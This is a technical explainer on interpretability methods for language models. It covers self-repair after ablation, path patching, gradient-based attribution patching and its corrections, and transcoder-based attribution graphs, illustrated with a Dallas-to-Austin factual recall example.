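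| Removes Texas and holds only the late component fixed | 2.0 |
| Removes Texas and lets everything respond | 1.3 |

Researchers call this kind of compensation *self-repair*.

### How much models compensate

McGrath and colleagues measured self-repair on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", in a 32-layer model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. For each layer at the last position, they measured its direct contribution to the logit of the model's top prediction and how much that logit fell when they *ablated* the layer, here by replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer should also disrupt later layers that depend on it.

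To find out why, they ablated one layer and recalculated the direct contribution of every later one. Two kinds of change stood out:

- *Later attention contributed more.* In the examples they show, attention layer 20 partly took over from an earlier attention layer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.
- *Late MLPs subtracted less.* Some of these normally lower the logit of the model's top prediction, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

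In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. The size of attention layer 23's direct contribution explained 92 per cent of the variance in the compensation for that layer, and nearly all of this compensation came from the MLPs. The model showed self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and that earlier researchers had suspected was the cause.

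Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. In Pythia-1B, the model showed self-repair for many of the later heads, on average over a million tokens. But the amount varied a lot from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, in which case removing a useful head improved the prediction.

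Part of this compensation doesn't involve any other head or MLP. Removing a component usually makes the final vector smaller, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If $S$ and $S'$ are the normalisation factors before and after the ablation, and nothing else responds, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

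where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. Take a token with a logit of 10, a head that contributes 0.5 of it, and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02. The change is $0.02 \times 10 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.31$, so a 2 per cent rescaling hides almost 40 per cent of the head's contribution. The same rescaling would hide much less of a contribution to a logit difference of 3, only 0.05 out of 0.5, because there is less for it to enlarge. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30 per cent of the self-repair they observed.

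Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the component's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. This definition is sensible for a head whose effect is mostly direct, but it would be misleading for the Texas feature. The formula gives $-1.3 - (-0.4) = -0.9$ for that feature, which they would classify as damage to later components rather than repair. The total hides the 0.7 because the loss of "say Austin" is larger. An intermediate concept probably has most of its effect through later components, so the researcher needs to record how each of those changes, as McGrath and colleagues did for layers.

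### Backups and counterweights

The late component in the Texas example could restore 0.7 in two ways. It might be a *backup*, which contributes nothing while Texas is active and adds 0.7 when Texas is missing. Or it might be a *counterweight*, which subtracts 0.7 while Texas is active and stops when Texas is missing. Removing Texas lowers the logit difference by 1.3 in either case. We can tell them apart with direct logit attribution on the normal run, where the backup would score 0 and the counterweight −0.7.

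The best-known backups are in GPT-2 small, where three attention heads help produce the correct name in the sentences about John and Mary. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the logit difference by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

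To find such backups, Gong and colleagues rank candidates by how much their importance increases when the three main heads are removed. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best score they calculated on the intact model alone.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair comes from counterweights. They gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters statements to judge as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried slightly more than half of the verdict. They then varied the signal in these neurons by degrees. At a dose $\lambda$ of 1 the signal has its normal value, at 0 it favours neither verdict, and at −1 it favours the opposite one. A backup that switches on should stay flat until the signal falls below some level. Most of the later components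 they tested changed in a nearly straight line instead:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $E$ is the component's contribution to the verdict, "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the dose, and $\gamma$ is the slope. The late component in the Texas example would have $\text{own} = 0$ and $\gamma = -0.7$. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights.

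The straight lines are good evidence against a sudden switch in these components, but weaker evidence that the response is exactly linear, because Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to three doses and tested it on two more in between. They also chose components that promote or suppress words about truth, so the proportion of counterweights may differ in other components. They attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation to normalisation. This is far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, perhaps partly because Ahmad and colleagues measured a difference between logits.

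Patrawala and colleagues' results also suggest that some layers oppose earlier layers' contributions even without an intervention. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they reduced it, the opposition weakened roughly in proportion. Weaker opposition and a stronger backup response can both compensate for a removal in the same model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. Other heads that had been suppressing the answer almost stopped doing so, while the net response of the backup heads grew.

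A small fall after removing Texas is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use Texas. If the fall is smaller than the removed component's direct contribution, something is probably compensating. The researcher can then hold the later components fixed to find which one, or remove the suspected backup as well. Replacing Texas with California does not avoid the problem, because a counterweight would respond to that change too.

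### Which components turn "France" into "Paris"

Before these studies of self-repair, Lv and colleagues used path patching to study a single-hop task, recalling a country's capital. They put 15 countries into 15 sentence templates, such as "As we all know, the capital of France is", and measured each attention head's effect on the final residual stream of GPT-2 small. The model has 12 layers of 12 heads each, and layers are numbered from 0 below.

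Two heads, one in layer 9 and one in layer 10, helped the correct answer most. Both attend mainly to the country's name and copy it to the last position. The layer 9 head also does some of the lookup, since its output for a country includes a few capitals. When Lv and colleagues asked the model for the developer of a product, the layer 9 head was inactive but the layer 10 head remained active.

To study the MLPs, Lv and colleagues approximated each MLP's output as a weighted sum of the attention heads' outputs and the incoming residual stream, plus a constant vector. In layer 9, most heads had negative weights, so the MLP partly cancelled their outputs. The important head had the largest positive weight. They conclude that this MLP amplifies the country's name, but the weight was only 0.08, so any amplification was slight.

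The capital first becomes more probable than the country after the MLP in layer 10. Yet decoding that MLP's output by itself gives both words a probability of about zero. The output is nearly perpendicular to both word vectors, but it still moves the residual stream away from the country and towards the capital. Within the plane that contains the two word vectors, the MLP's constant part has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the direction from the country to the capital. A list of the words that a component promotes most can therefore miss its effect on which of two words is more probable. A logit difference is more likely to reveal that effect.

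This suggests that attention brings the country to the end of the prompt and an MLP converts it into the capital. Which effects count as direct also depends on what path patching holds fixed. Lv and colleagues used the procedure from *Interpretability in the Wild*, which lets MLP outputs change, so a head that only copies "France" can count as having a direct effect on "Paris".

The account doesn't fully fit every model. In OPT-1.3B, given a prompt about the capital of England, the constant part of a similar MLP pointed from "England" mostly towards the word "not" (0.78) and only slightly towards "London" (0.10). The last layer of several models also suppressed the correct capital. When the experimenters counteracted this in GPT-2 small, the capital's probability rose to about 26 per cent, which looks like another case of a constant opposing effect.

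Lv and colleagues had less success finding out what makes the two heads copy a country's name. Many earlier heads each had a very small influence. They suspect that several paths work together, so that when they patched one, another could compensate.

### Following a longer chain

Tang and colleagues (2026) used path patching to trace a chain of four steps in CodeLlama-13B, on their texts about objects in numbered boxes. They worked backwards. First they looked for the heads with the strongest effect on the output, then they made those heads the receivers and looked for the heads that affected them, and so on. At each stage they averaged the scores over 200 examples that the model had answered correctly. They found four groups:

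| Group | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| A | Last token, later layers | Attends to the right object and raises its logit |
| B | Last token, middle layers | Attends to the box number in the question and passes the object's place in the list to A |
| C | Box number in the question, middle layers | Attends to the previous mention of that number and passes the object's place to B |
| D | Previous mention of the number, early layers | Attends to the phrase about that box and passes the object's place to C |

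The information travels from D to A. Until the last step, it concerns the object's place in the list rather than the object itself. Ordinary patching at the last token had suggested the same, but couldn't show which heads supplied the information.

An object can be in a box because the opening sentence put it there or because of a later instruction. Tang and colleagues traced the two cases separately and found 106 heads for the first and 118 for the second. The two sets shared a fair number of heads in groups A and B, but very few in C and D. Yet exchanging group D between the two sets reduced accuracy less than exchanging any other group. Different heads apparently perform much the same function, so finding the heads on one path doesn't establish that the same heads will matter when the wording changes.

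Path patching takes a lot of compute. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about 508,000 pairs of heads in different layers, and each pair needs its own final run for every prompt. Working backwards avoids most of these runs, but Llama 3.1 70B still required so much compute that Tang and colleagues checked their findings on the much smaller Gemma-2 2B instead. In Gemma, the heads they first selected for the later instruction weren't enough to reproduce the model's behaviour, and they had to add more to reach 90 per cent of its accuracy.

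In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removing the retrieval heads entirely made selected backup heads contribute more. Removing only the retrieval heads' direct input to selected later heads barely changed the backups' contribution or slightly reduced it. Someone who patched only the direct path from a head to its backup could therefore conclude that the two were unrelated.

Path patching also works poorly when the right answer depends on the absence of something. If a text says to remove the jar from a box, the model has to avoid naming the jar. It's hard to write a matching comparison prompt because an object must be in the box before it can be removed. For these cases, Tang and colleagues trained probes. They found a "removed" tag at the object's token, and when they erased it in early layers, the model named the object again.

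## Estimating many effects at once with gradients

Patching requires at least one model run for each component tested. That is practical for a few dozen layers, but not for neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 MLP neurons in each of its 32 layers, so patching every neuron at every position of a ten-token prompt would take about 4.6 million runs. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) put the number of neurons to test at 2.7 billion for Chinchilla 70B and a 1,024-token prompt. Researchers therefore often estimate all the effects at once, then patch only the components with the largest estimates.

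### Attribution patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed treating the model as if it responded to each patch in a straight line. Let $M$ be the logit difference between Austin and Sacramento, $a$ a component's activation on the Dallas prompt, and $a'$ its activation on the Oakland prompt. Then

$$M(a') - M(a) \approx (a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

The left side is the effect that patching would measure. The derivative on the right is the change in the logit difference per unit change in the activation. If a neuron's activation is 2.0 on the Dallas prompt and 0.5 on the Oakland prompt, and the derivative is 0.3, the estimated effect is $-1.5 \times 0.3 = -0.45$.

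One backward pass gives the derivatives for every component. It starts at the logit difference and works back through the layers, using each layer's derivatives to compute those of the layer before it. Two forward passes, one for each prompt, supply all the activations. Without a comparison prompt, a researcher can set $a'$ to zero and estimate the effect of removing each component, which takes only one forward pass.

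The derivative includes every route through later layers, so this estimates the total effect. Blocking the gradient at chosen later components estimates the direct effect instead. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy applied the same approximation to the links between components and found that it beat the existing automated methods for finding circuits.

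### Where the straight line fails

Suppose a "say Austin" unit is silent unless its input is above zero, and then adds 0.8 times its input to the logit difference. On the Dallas prompt its input is 1.5, the sum of 2.0 from Texas and −0.5 from everything else, so the unit contributes $0.8 \times 1.5 = 1.2$. Without Texas its input is −0.5 and it contributes nothing, so the true effect of removing Texas is to lower the logit difference by 1.2.

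The gradient in the original run is 0.8, which gives a predicted fall of $2.0 \times 0.8 = 1.6$. This is too large because the contribution stops falling once the unit switches off. In a comparison run without Texas, the unit is already off and the gradient is 0, so the predicted effect of Texas is also 0.

Backup components cause a similar error. If a backup switches on only when Texas is missing, its slope is zero in the original run, so the estimate leaves out its compensation. A counterweight that responds linearly, like most of those Ahmad and colleagues found, wouldn't cause this error.

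Kramár and colleagues identified two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components, and their corrected method, AtP\*, has a repair for each.

The first is saturated attention. Suppose a head gives 99 per cent of its attention to "Dallas", and a patch lowers the raw attention score for that position by 6. The head's attention to "Dallas" would fall to about 20 per cent, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 6 percentage points, because attention changes very little with the score near 99 per cent. Recalculating the attention weights exactly, and using the gradient only for what happens afterwards, fixes this. Doing so for all heads takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

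The second is cancellation. If a neuron adds 1.0 to the score directly and subtracts 0.9 through later layers, its total effect is 0.1. If the gradient estimates the indirect part as −0.99, an error of 10 per cent, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values. That takes 32 backward passes in a 32-layer model, or about half as many if the researcher reuses intermediate results. Taking absolute values also discards the sign, so the researcher can't tell whether a neuron raises or lowers the score for Austin.

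They tested both repairs on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. In one pair of prompts, the model had to name the country of Barcelona or Beijing, a single-hop lookup much like the one from Dallas to Texas. Plain attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than any gradient-free alternative, and the corrected version found some that it had missed. In the city example, the second repair recovered three important neurons. Two of these had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as one would expect from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so its error must have had another cause.

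### Other corrections

*Integrated gradients* averages the gradient along the path from one activation to the other:

$$(a' - a)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a + t(a'-a)}\,dt$$

In the threshold example, the slope is 0 for a quarter of the path and 0.8 for the rest. The average is 0.6, which gives the correct answer, $0.6 \times 2.0 = 1.2$. In practice researchers use a limited number of points. Ten evenly spaced points ending at the full value of Texas would give 1.28.

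However, each component has its own path, so this loses most of the speed of attribution patching. Zhang and Wang (2026) estimate in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that using ten points per attention head would take about 25 GPU-days for a single task in an 8-billion-parameter model. Faster versions blend the input vectors of the two prompts and compute gradients for all components at each step, but this changes every component at once, so the result may not match the effect of patching just one.

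Zhang and Wang instead add the next term of the Taylor series, $\frac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. This term accounts for curvature in the later layers, which they found to be the main source of error, and takes one more backward pass for each component they correct. The correction can overshoot when the patch is large. On sentences like the ones about John and Mary, it raised the error in Pythia-410M from 22 to 47 per cent. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18 per cent. The correction would also not help with the threshold example, because the second derivative is zero on both sides of the threshold.

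The same term can help identify unreliable estimates. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the original estimate and flag a component if the ratio is above 0.3. In Pythia-410M, this caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. But it flagged 40 per cent of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large.

*Relevance patching* replaces the gradient with a set of rules and takes the same amount of compute as attribution patching. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) adapts these rules from an older method for explaining neural networks. For a nonlinear function, the rule divides the output by the input and treats the ratio as a constant. This can help with SiLU, a smooth function that many current models use in their MLPs. At an input of about −1.28, SiLU's output is about −0.28 and its slope is zero. An estimate based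 on the gradient would therefore be zero, although setting the input to zero would raise the output by 0.28. The ratio is about 0.22, and multiplying it by the 1.28 change in input gives the correct increase of 0.28.

Another rule halves the gradient in MLPs that multiply two numbers which both depend on the same input. If the numbers are 2 and 3, the output is 6, but multiplying the input by the full gradient gives 12, because a small change in the input affects both numbers. Halving the gradient brings the total back to 6. Further rules treat the attention weights and the scaling in normalisation layers as constants. Because the attention weights are held constant, the method can't detect that Texas changed where a head attends.

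These rules aim to divide a total into shares that add up, which isn't quite the same as predicting what a patch would do. In the threshold example they give Texas 1.6 and the other inputs −0.4. The shares add up correctly to 1.2, but Texas's share is still not the effect of removing it. (Graphs built from transcoders avoid this approximation for direct interactions between features, which they make linear.)

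In the newest correction, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that on a single prompt, the errors for most components have the same sign. They patch a small sample of components and add the median error to the estimates for all the unpatched ones. They use their remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates.

### How closely the estimates match real patching

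Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and relevance patching with real patching on 100 sentences like the John and Mary example. The table gives each method's correlation with real patching for three of the eight models they tested, where 1 means perfect correlation.

| Model | MLP outputs, gradient | MLP outputs, relevance | Residual stream, gradient | Residual stream, relevance |
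|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.391 | 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.230 | 0.549 |

The first row is the most striking, but the last is probably more relevant to current models. Relevance patching helped there too, but its estimates still matched the real effects fairly poorly. A high correlation also doesn't mean the estimated sizes are right, since doubling every estimate would leave the correlation unchanged.

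Zhang and Wang measured the sizes. They took the five attention heads or other components with the largest real effects and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of real effects. On factual prompts, the errors were large and the corrections helped only a little:

| Model, factual prompts | Attribution patching | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
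| Pythia-410M | 69% | 64% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42% | 32% | 32% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 52% | 41% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 49% | too expensive |
| Gemma-2 9B | 61% | 57% | too expensive |

On the John and Mary sentences, by contrast, the five-step correction reduced the error from 20 to 4 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B.

The factual results are puzzling because the two methods leave almost identical errors, even though integrated gradients should give the exact effect of patching a single component with enough steps, and the five-step correction approximates the same quantity. Either both methods failed to capture abrupt changes along the path, or something other than curvature makes the estimates differ from the measured effects. Zhang and Wang also made their factual comparison prompts by replacing one token with a random one, which is a harsher change than replacing Dallas with Oakland, so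 the errors on a well-matched pair could be smaller.

Nobody has compared all the corrections on the same task. Zhang and Wang left out AtP\* and relevance patching because those methods work on components of a different size. Arora and colleagues, who used relevance patching to find their sparse circuits of neurons, also tested it on a public benchmark for circuit-finding methods, which measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, averaged over circuits of different sizes. In Llama 3.1, relevance patching and plain attribution patching of links tied at 0.08, where 0 is perfect and random selection scores 0.74. The best version of integrated gradients for links scored 0.10. So the more elaborate methods have no clear advantage for whole heads and MLPs, although Arora and colleagues found relevance patching clearly better than integrated gradients for single neurons.

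For a single prompt, the method of Zhang and colleagues looks promising. On factual completion in Gemma-2 9B, 256 real measurements per layer reduced the error by 26 per cent compared with using the same time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates. In Qwen3-32B the reduction was 17.5 per cent. But in Gemma, both approaches found the ten most important neurons almost perfectly, so someone who only wants to know which neurons matter most on the Dallas prompt could skip the correction and patch the few hundred with the largest estimates.

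Zhang and colleagues report a larger gain from a separate correction for each attention head, learned from earlier prompts. It reduced the error by 75 to 79 per cent on factual completion in two Qwen models. This is the error in estimating each head's average effect over many prompts, so we can't infer from it how accurate the estimates are for one question. On the John and Mary task, the correction raised the error by 52 per cent in one of the models.

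### Kobe Bryant and the capital of California

An early application to a question with several hops came from Anthropic in 2024. Researchers there gave Claude 3 Sonnet the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", whose answer is Sacramento. They had trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few active features from a very large set, on the residual stream halfway through the model. For a feature with activity $f$ and direction $d$, the attribution was

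$$f\,\left(d \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial h}\right)$$

where $h$ is the residual-stream vector and $M$ is the logit of "Sacramento" minus that of "Albany". The researchers then ablated the features by setting their activity to zero, one at a time, and measured the real change.

The five features with the largest ablation effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The same five had the highest attributions, in a different order. Eight of the ten features with the highest attributions were also in the top ten by ablation, compared with only three of the ten most active features. The California feature was the 97th most active, so a researcher who looked only at the most active features would probably have missed it.

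When the researchers asked about the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, the Kobe Bryant and Lakers features still mattered, but the California feature had little effect. This makes it less likely that California mattered only because the model associates it with Bryant. But the researchers described the example as somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts the method found mostly features of the input or the output. An autoencoder at one layer can only show an intermediate concept that the model represents at that layer and still uses in later layers.

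### From Dallas to Austin in single neurons

Arora and colleagues at Transluce applied relevance patching to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 questions about state capitals. They had no comparison prompts, so they estimated the effect of removing each neuron. Their score was the sum of the five highest logits, and they kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5 per cent of it. Unlike a logit difference, this score can pick out neurons that promote all capitals equally.

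Arora and colleagues picked out 23 neurons by hand on the Dallas question and sorted them into six groups, labelled "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". To test a group, they multiplied the activity of its neurons by a number between −4 and 4 and looked at the model's top prediction. This changed the prediction for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state instead. This is what one would expect if those neurons supply the state and others supply the request for a capital. It would be stronger evidence if inserting the corresponding neurons for California produced "Sacramento".

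They also steered a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 on every question. Varying its activity between zero and twice the normal level could change the top answer from the capital to the state (for example, from "Austin" to "Texas") on most questions. This is consistent with the model computing the state first, then using this neuron to get to the capital. But a neuron that only lowers the scores of state names would produce the same change.

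Choosing and naming groups by hand leaves room for wishful interpretation. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) automates both steps. It uses gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to a neuron's activity and how much the neuron contributes to each candidate answer. An algorithm groups neurons that are similar in both respects, and a language model describes each group. A description's score measures how well another model can predict the group's attributions from it. On the capitals task, descriptions by language models predicted the groups' effects on the output better than human descriptions did, with an average correlation of 0.81 against 0.65, and did about equally well on the inputs. But the attributions are themselves gradient estimates, so a description could score well and still be wrong about what would happen if someone changed the neurons.

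## Building a graph of influence between features

A ranking of neurons by their effect on "Austin" doesn't show which neurons activate which others. A graph could show this, with an arrow from a "Texas" unit to a "say Austin" unit and a number for the strength of the influence. But one unit usually affects a later one through the MLPs in between, and because those are nonlinear, any single number is only an approximation.

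Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, proposed a method for calculating exactly how much each feature directly contributes to each later one on a single prompt. They replace the MLPs with a more interpretable substitute and hold the model's other nonlinear parts fixed. The result is an *attribution graph*.

### Training a transcoder

The substitute is a *transcoder*, a network trained to imitate an MLP layer. It takes the layer's input and predicts its output using many more units, only a few of which are active at a time. Each unit is a feature with an *encoder* vector, which determines what activates it, and a *decoder* vector, which is what it adds to the output. A transcoder describes a step of computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder, like the one in the Kobe Bryant experiment, describes what a model represents at one point.

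In a per-layer transcoder, a feature contributes only to the output of its own layer. Ameisen and colleagues mainly use a *cross-layer transcoder*, whose features read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

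Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ contains the activities of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the prediction of the MLP's true output $y^{\ell}$. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimises

$$\sum_{\ell}\lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\,a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

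The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises roughly the number of active features, because tanh levels off at 1. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy, and $c$ sets how quickly the penalty levels off.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent, so it missed a substantial part of what the MLPs do. Training also takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one H100 GPU for a 2-million-feature transcoder on Gemma-2 2B, and about 3,800 hours for a 5-million-feature one on Gemma-2 9B.

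### Matching the model on one prompt

Replacing every MLP with the transcoder's predictions gives a *replacement model*. Ameisen and colleagues tested one on a small 18-layer research model, using ordinary text on which the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. The two models had the same top token on 50 per cent of these prompts. Excluding the more confident predictions makes this a fairly hard test, but the models still disagreed often. One reason is that a wrong output in an early layer changes the input to every later layer, so errors accumulate.

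To explain a single prompt more closely, they therefore build a *local replacement model*:

1. Run the original model on the Dallas prompt. Record its activations, its attention weights, and the numbers by which its normalisation layers divide.
2. Apply the transcoder to the recorded activations to find the active features and their predictions.
3. At each layer and position, subtract the prediction from the MLP's true output, and add the difference back as a constant called an *error node*.
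4. Keep the attention weights and the normalisation divisors fixed at their recorded values.

If an MLP's true output is $(5, 2)$ and the features predict $(4.2, 2.3)$, the error node is the difference, $(0.8, -0.3)$. With these corrections, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model.

However, this agreement is guaranteed, so it isn't evidence that the features are right. A transcoder with no active features would also match perfectly, because the error nodes would supply every MLP output. The important measure is how much of the answer depends on the error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

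### Calculating the edges

The graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the error nodes, and the logits of the likeliest next tokens. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\!\top} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\ell \,\to\, c_t,\ell_t}\; W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

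where $a_s$ is the source's activity, and $\ell$ and $c$ stand for layers and positions. The decoder vectors are what the source writes, and the encoder vector is what the target looks for. The Jacobian $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ describes how the model carries a vector from one place to the other. Unlike the Jacobian in the J-lens, it comes from this prompt alone and blocks every route through an MLP. Only the residual stream and the attention heads, with their recorded weights, remain.

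Suppose a Texas feature at "Dallas" has an activity of 4, and each unit writes $(1, 0)$. A head at the final "is" gives half its attention to "Dallas" and copies the first number into the second. The "say Austin" feature has the encoder $(0, 1)$. The edge is then

$$4 \times \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = 2$$

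The edge weight is exact because everything between the two features is linear. Vectors add in the residual stream, attention heads multiply them by fixed matrices and fixed attention weights, and normalisation divides them by a fixed number. If the Texas feature were twice as active, the edge weight would double. Influence that passes through an MLP appears as two or more edges with another feature in between. The total input to any feature is the sum of its incoming edge weights.

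The feature's threshold is still nonlinear. As with the gradient estimates, removing Texas could take "say Austin" below its threshold and switch it off. The edge therefore gives the exact contribution to the feature's input, but it doesn't always predict the change in the feature's activity. The contribution is also exact only for the local replacement model. The original model's MLPs could respond differently to the same change, and its attention weights could change too.

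One backward pass gives all the edges into one target, so the number of passes needed grows with the number of active features. For long prompts, researchers can work backward from the answer and calculate edges only for the most influential nodes they reach.

### Influence along every path

A direct edge from Texas to the answer leaves out whatever Texas contributes through "say Austin". To include it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide by the target's total, so that the shares entering each node add up to 1. These shares form a matrix $A$, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Influence along paths of every length is then

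$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The matrix $A^2$ contains the two-step paths, $A^3$ contains the three-step paths, and so on. The series ends because edges only run forward through the model.

Suppose the answer "Austin" gets 75 per cent of its input from the "say Austin" feature and 25 per cent directly from the "Texas" feature. "Say Austin" in turn gets 60 per cent of its input from "Texas" and 40 per cent from the "capital" feature.

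| Source | In one step | In two steps | Total influence on the answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "Say Austin" | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Texas | 0.25 | 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 | 0.70 |
| "Capital" | 0 | 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30 | 0.30 |

The paths in this small graph begin at the "Texas" and "capital" features, whose influences add up to 1. The "say Austin" feature passes on influence from both, so counting its influence as well brings the total above 1.

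Influence scores are computed from absolute values, so they don't show whether an edge raises or lowers its target. If a node receives 3 from one feature and −1 from another, their shares are 75 and 25 per cent. A feature that suppresses "Austin" can therefore score as high as one that promotes it. A score of 0.70 for Texas also doesn't mean that removing it would lower the logit by 70 per cent.

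When the graph includes several possible next tokens, Ameisen and colleagues weight the scores by the tokens' probabilities. This mixes features that favour "Austin" with features that favour other continuations. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) instead starts from a single chosen token with a weight of 1, so a feature's score is its share of the attribution for that token. The paper uses these scores to compare graphs before and after editing a fact, when the token of interest changes. The same method would also suit a comparison of Dallas with Oakland.

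### Pruning the graph and scoring what is left

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. The pruning algorithm ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together account for 80 per cent of the total influence. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by that node's influence on the output, and keeps the highest-scoring edges that together make up 98 per cent of the total score. This usually leaves about 10 per cent of the nodes and 0.2 per cent of the edges.

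Two scores measure how much of the computation a graph accounts for:

- The *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the output that one can trace back to the prompt's tokens, as opposed to error nodes.
- *Completeness* is the average share of a node's input that comes from something other than error nodes, with influential nodes counting for more.

The replacement score is stricter than completeness because an error anywhere along a path counts against the whole path. In a chain of three steps where each step gets 10 per cent of its input from error nodes, completeness is 0.90 but the replacement score is $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$.

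Both scores treat pruned nodes as errors, so they also show what pruning costs. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for a prompt in which the model completes an acronym:

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

At the default threshold, the graph is small enough for a person to read, but 30 per cent of the weighted input to its nodes is unexplained. The algorithm also scores each node separately. If a model represented Texas with fifty weak features, pruning could remove all of them even if their combined influence were large. A pruned graph without Texas is therefore only weak evidence that the model didn't use the concept.

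### The Dallas graph in Claude 3.5 Haiku

After pruning the graph, researchers name the features from the text that activates them and the words they promote, then combine related features into groups called *supernodes*. Grouping is necessary partly because transcoder features are often too specific. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", but no feature was active on all twelve, so that transcoder does not seem to have a general "say 'during'" feature.

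Grouping features requires judgement. In a graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the Michael Jordan group includes features for other celebrities and one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan.

Lindsey and colleagues grouped the main features for the Dallas prompt into "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The graph contains three routes to the answer:

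- *Through Texas.* The "Dallas" features, with some help from "state", activate the "Texas" features. These raise the logit of "Austin" directly and also activate "say Austin".
- *Through the request for a capital.* The "capital" features activate "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals in general and also activates "say Austin".
- *Directly from Dallas.* An edge runs from "Dallas" to "say Austin" without passing through "Texas".

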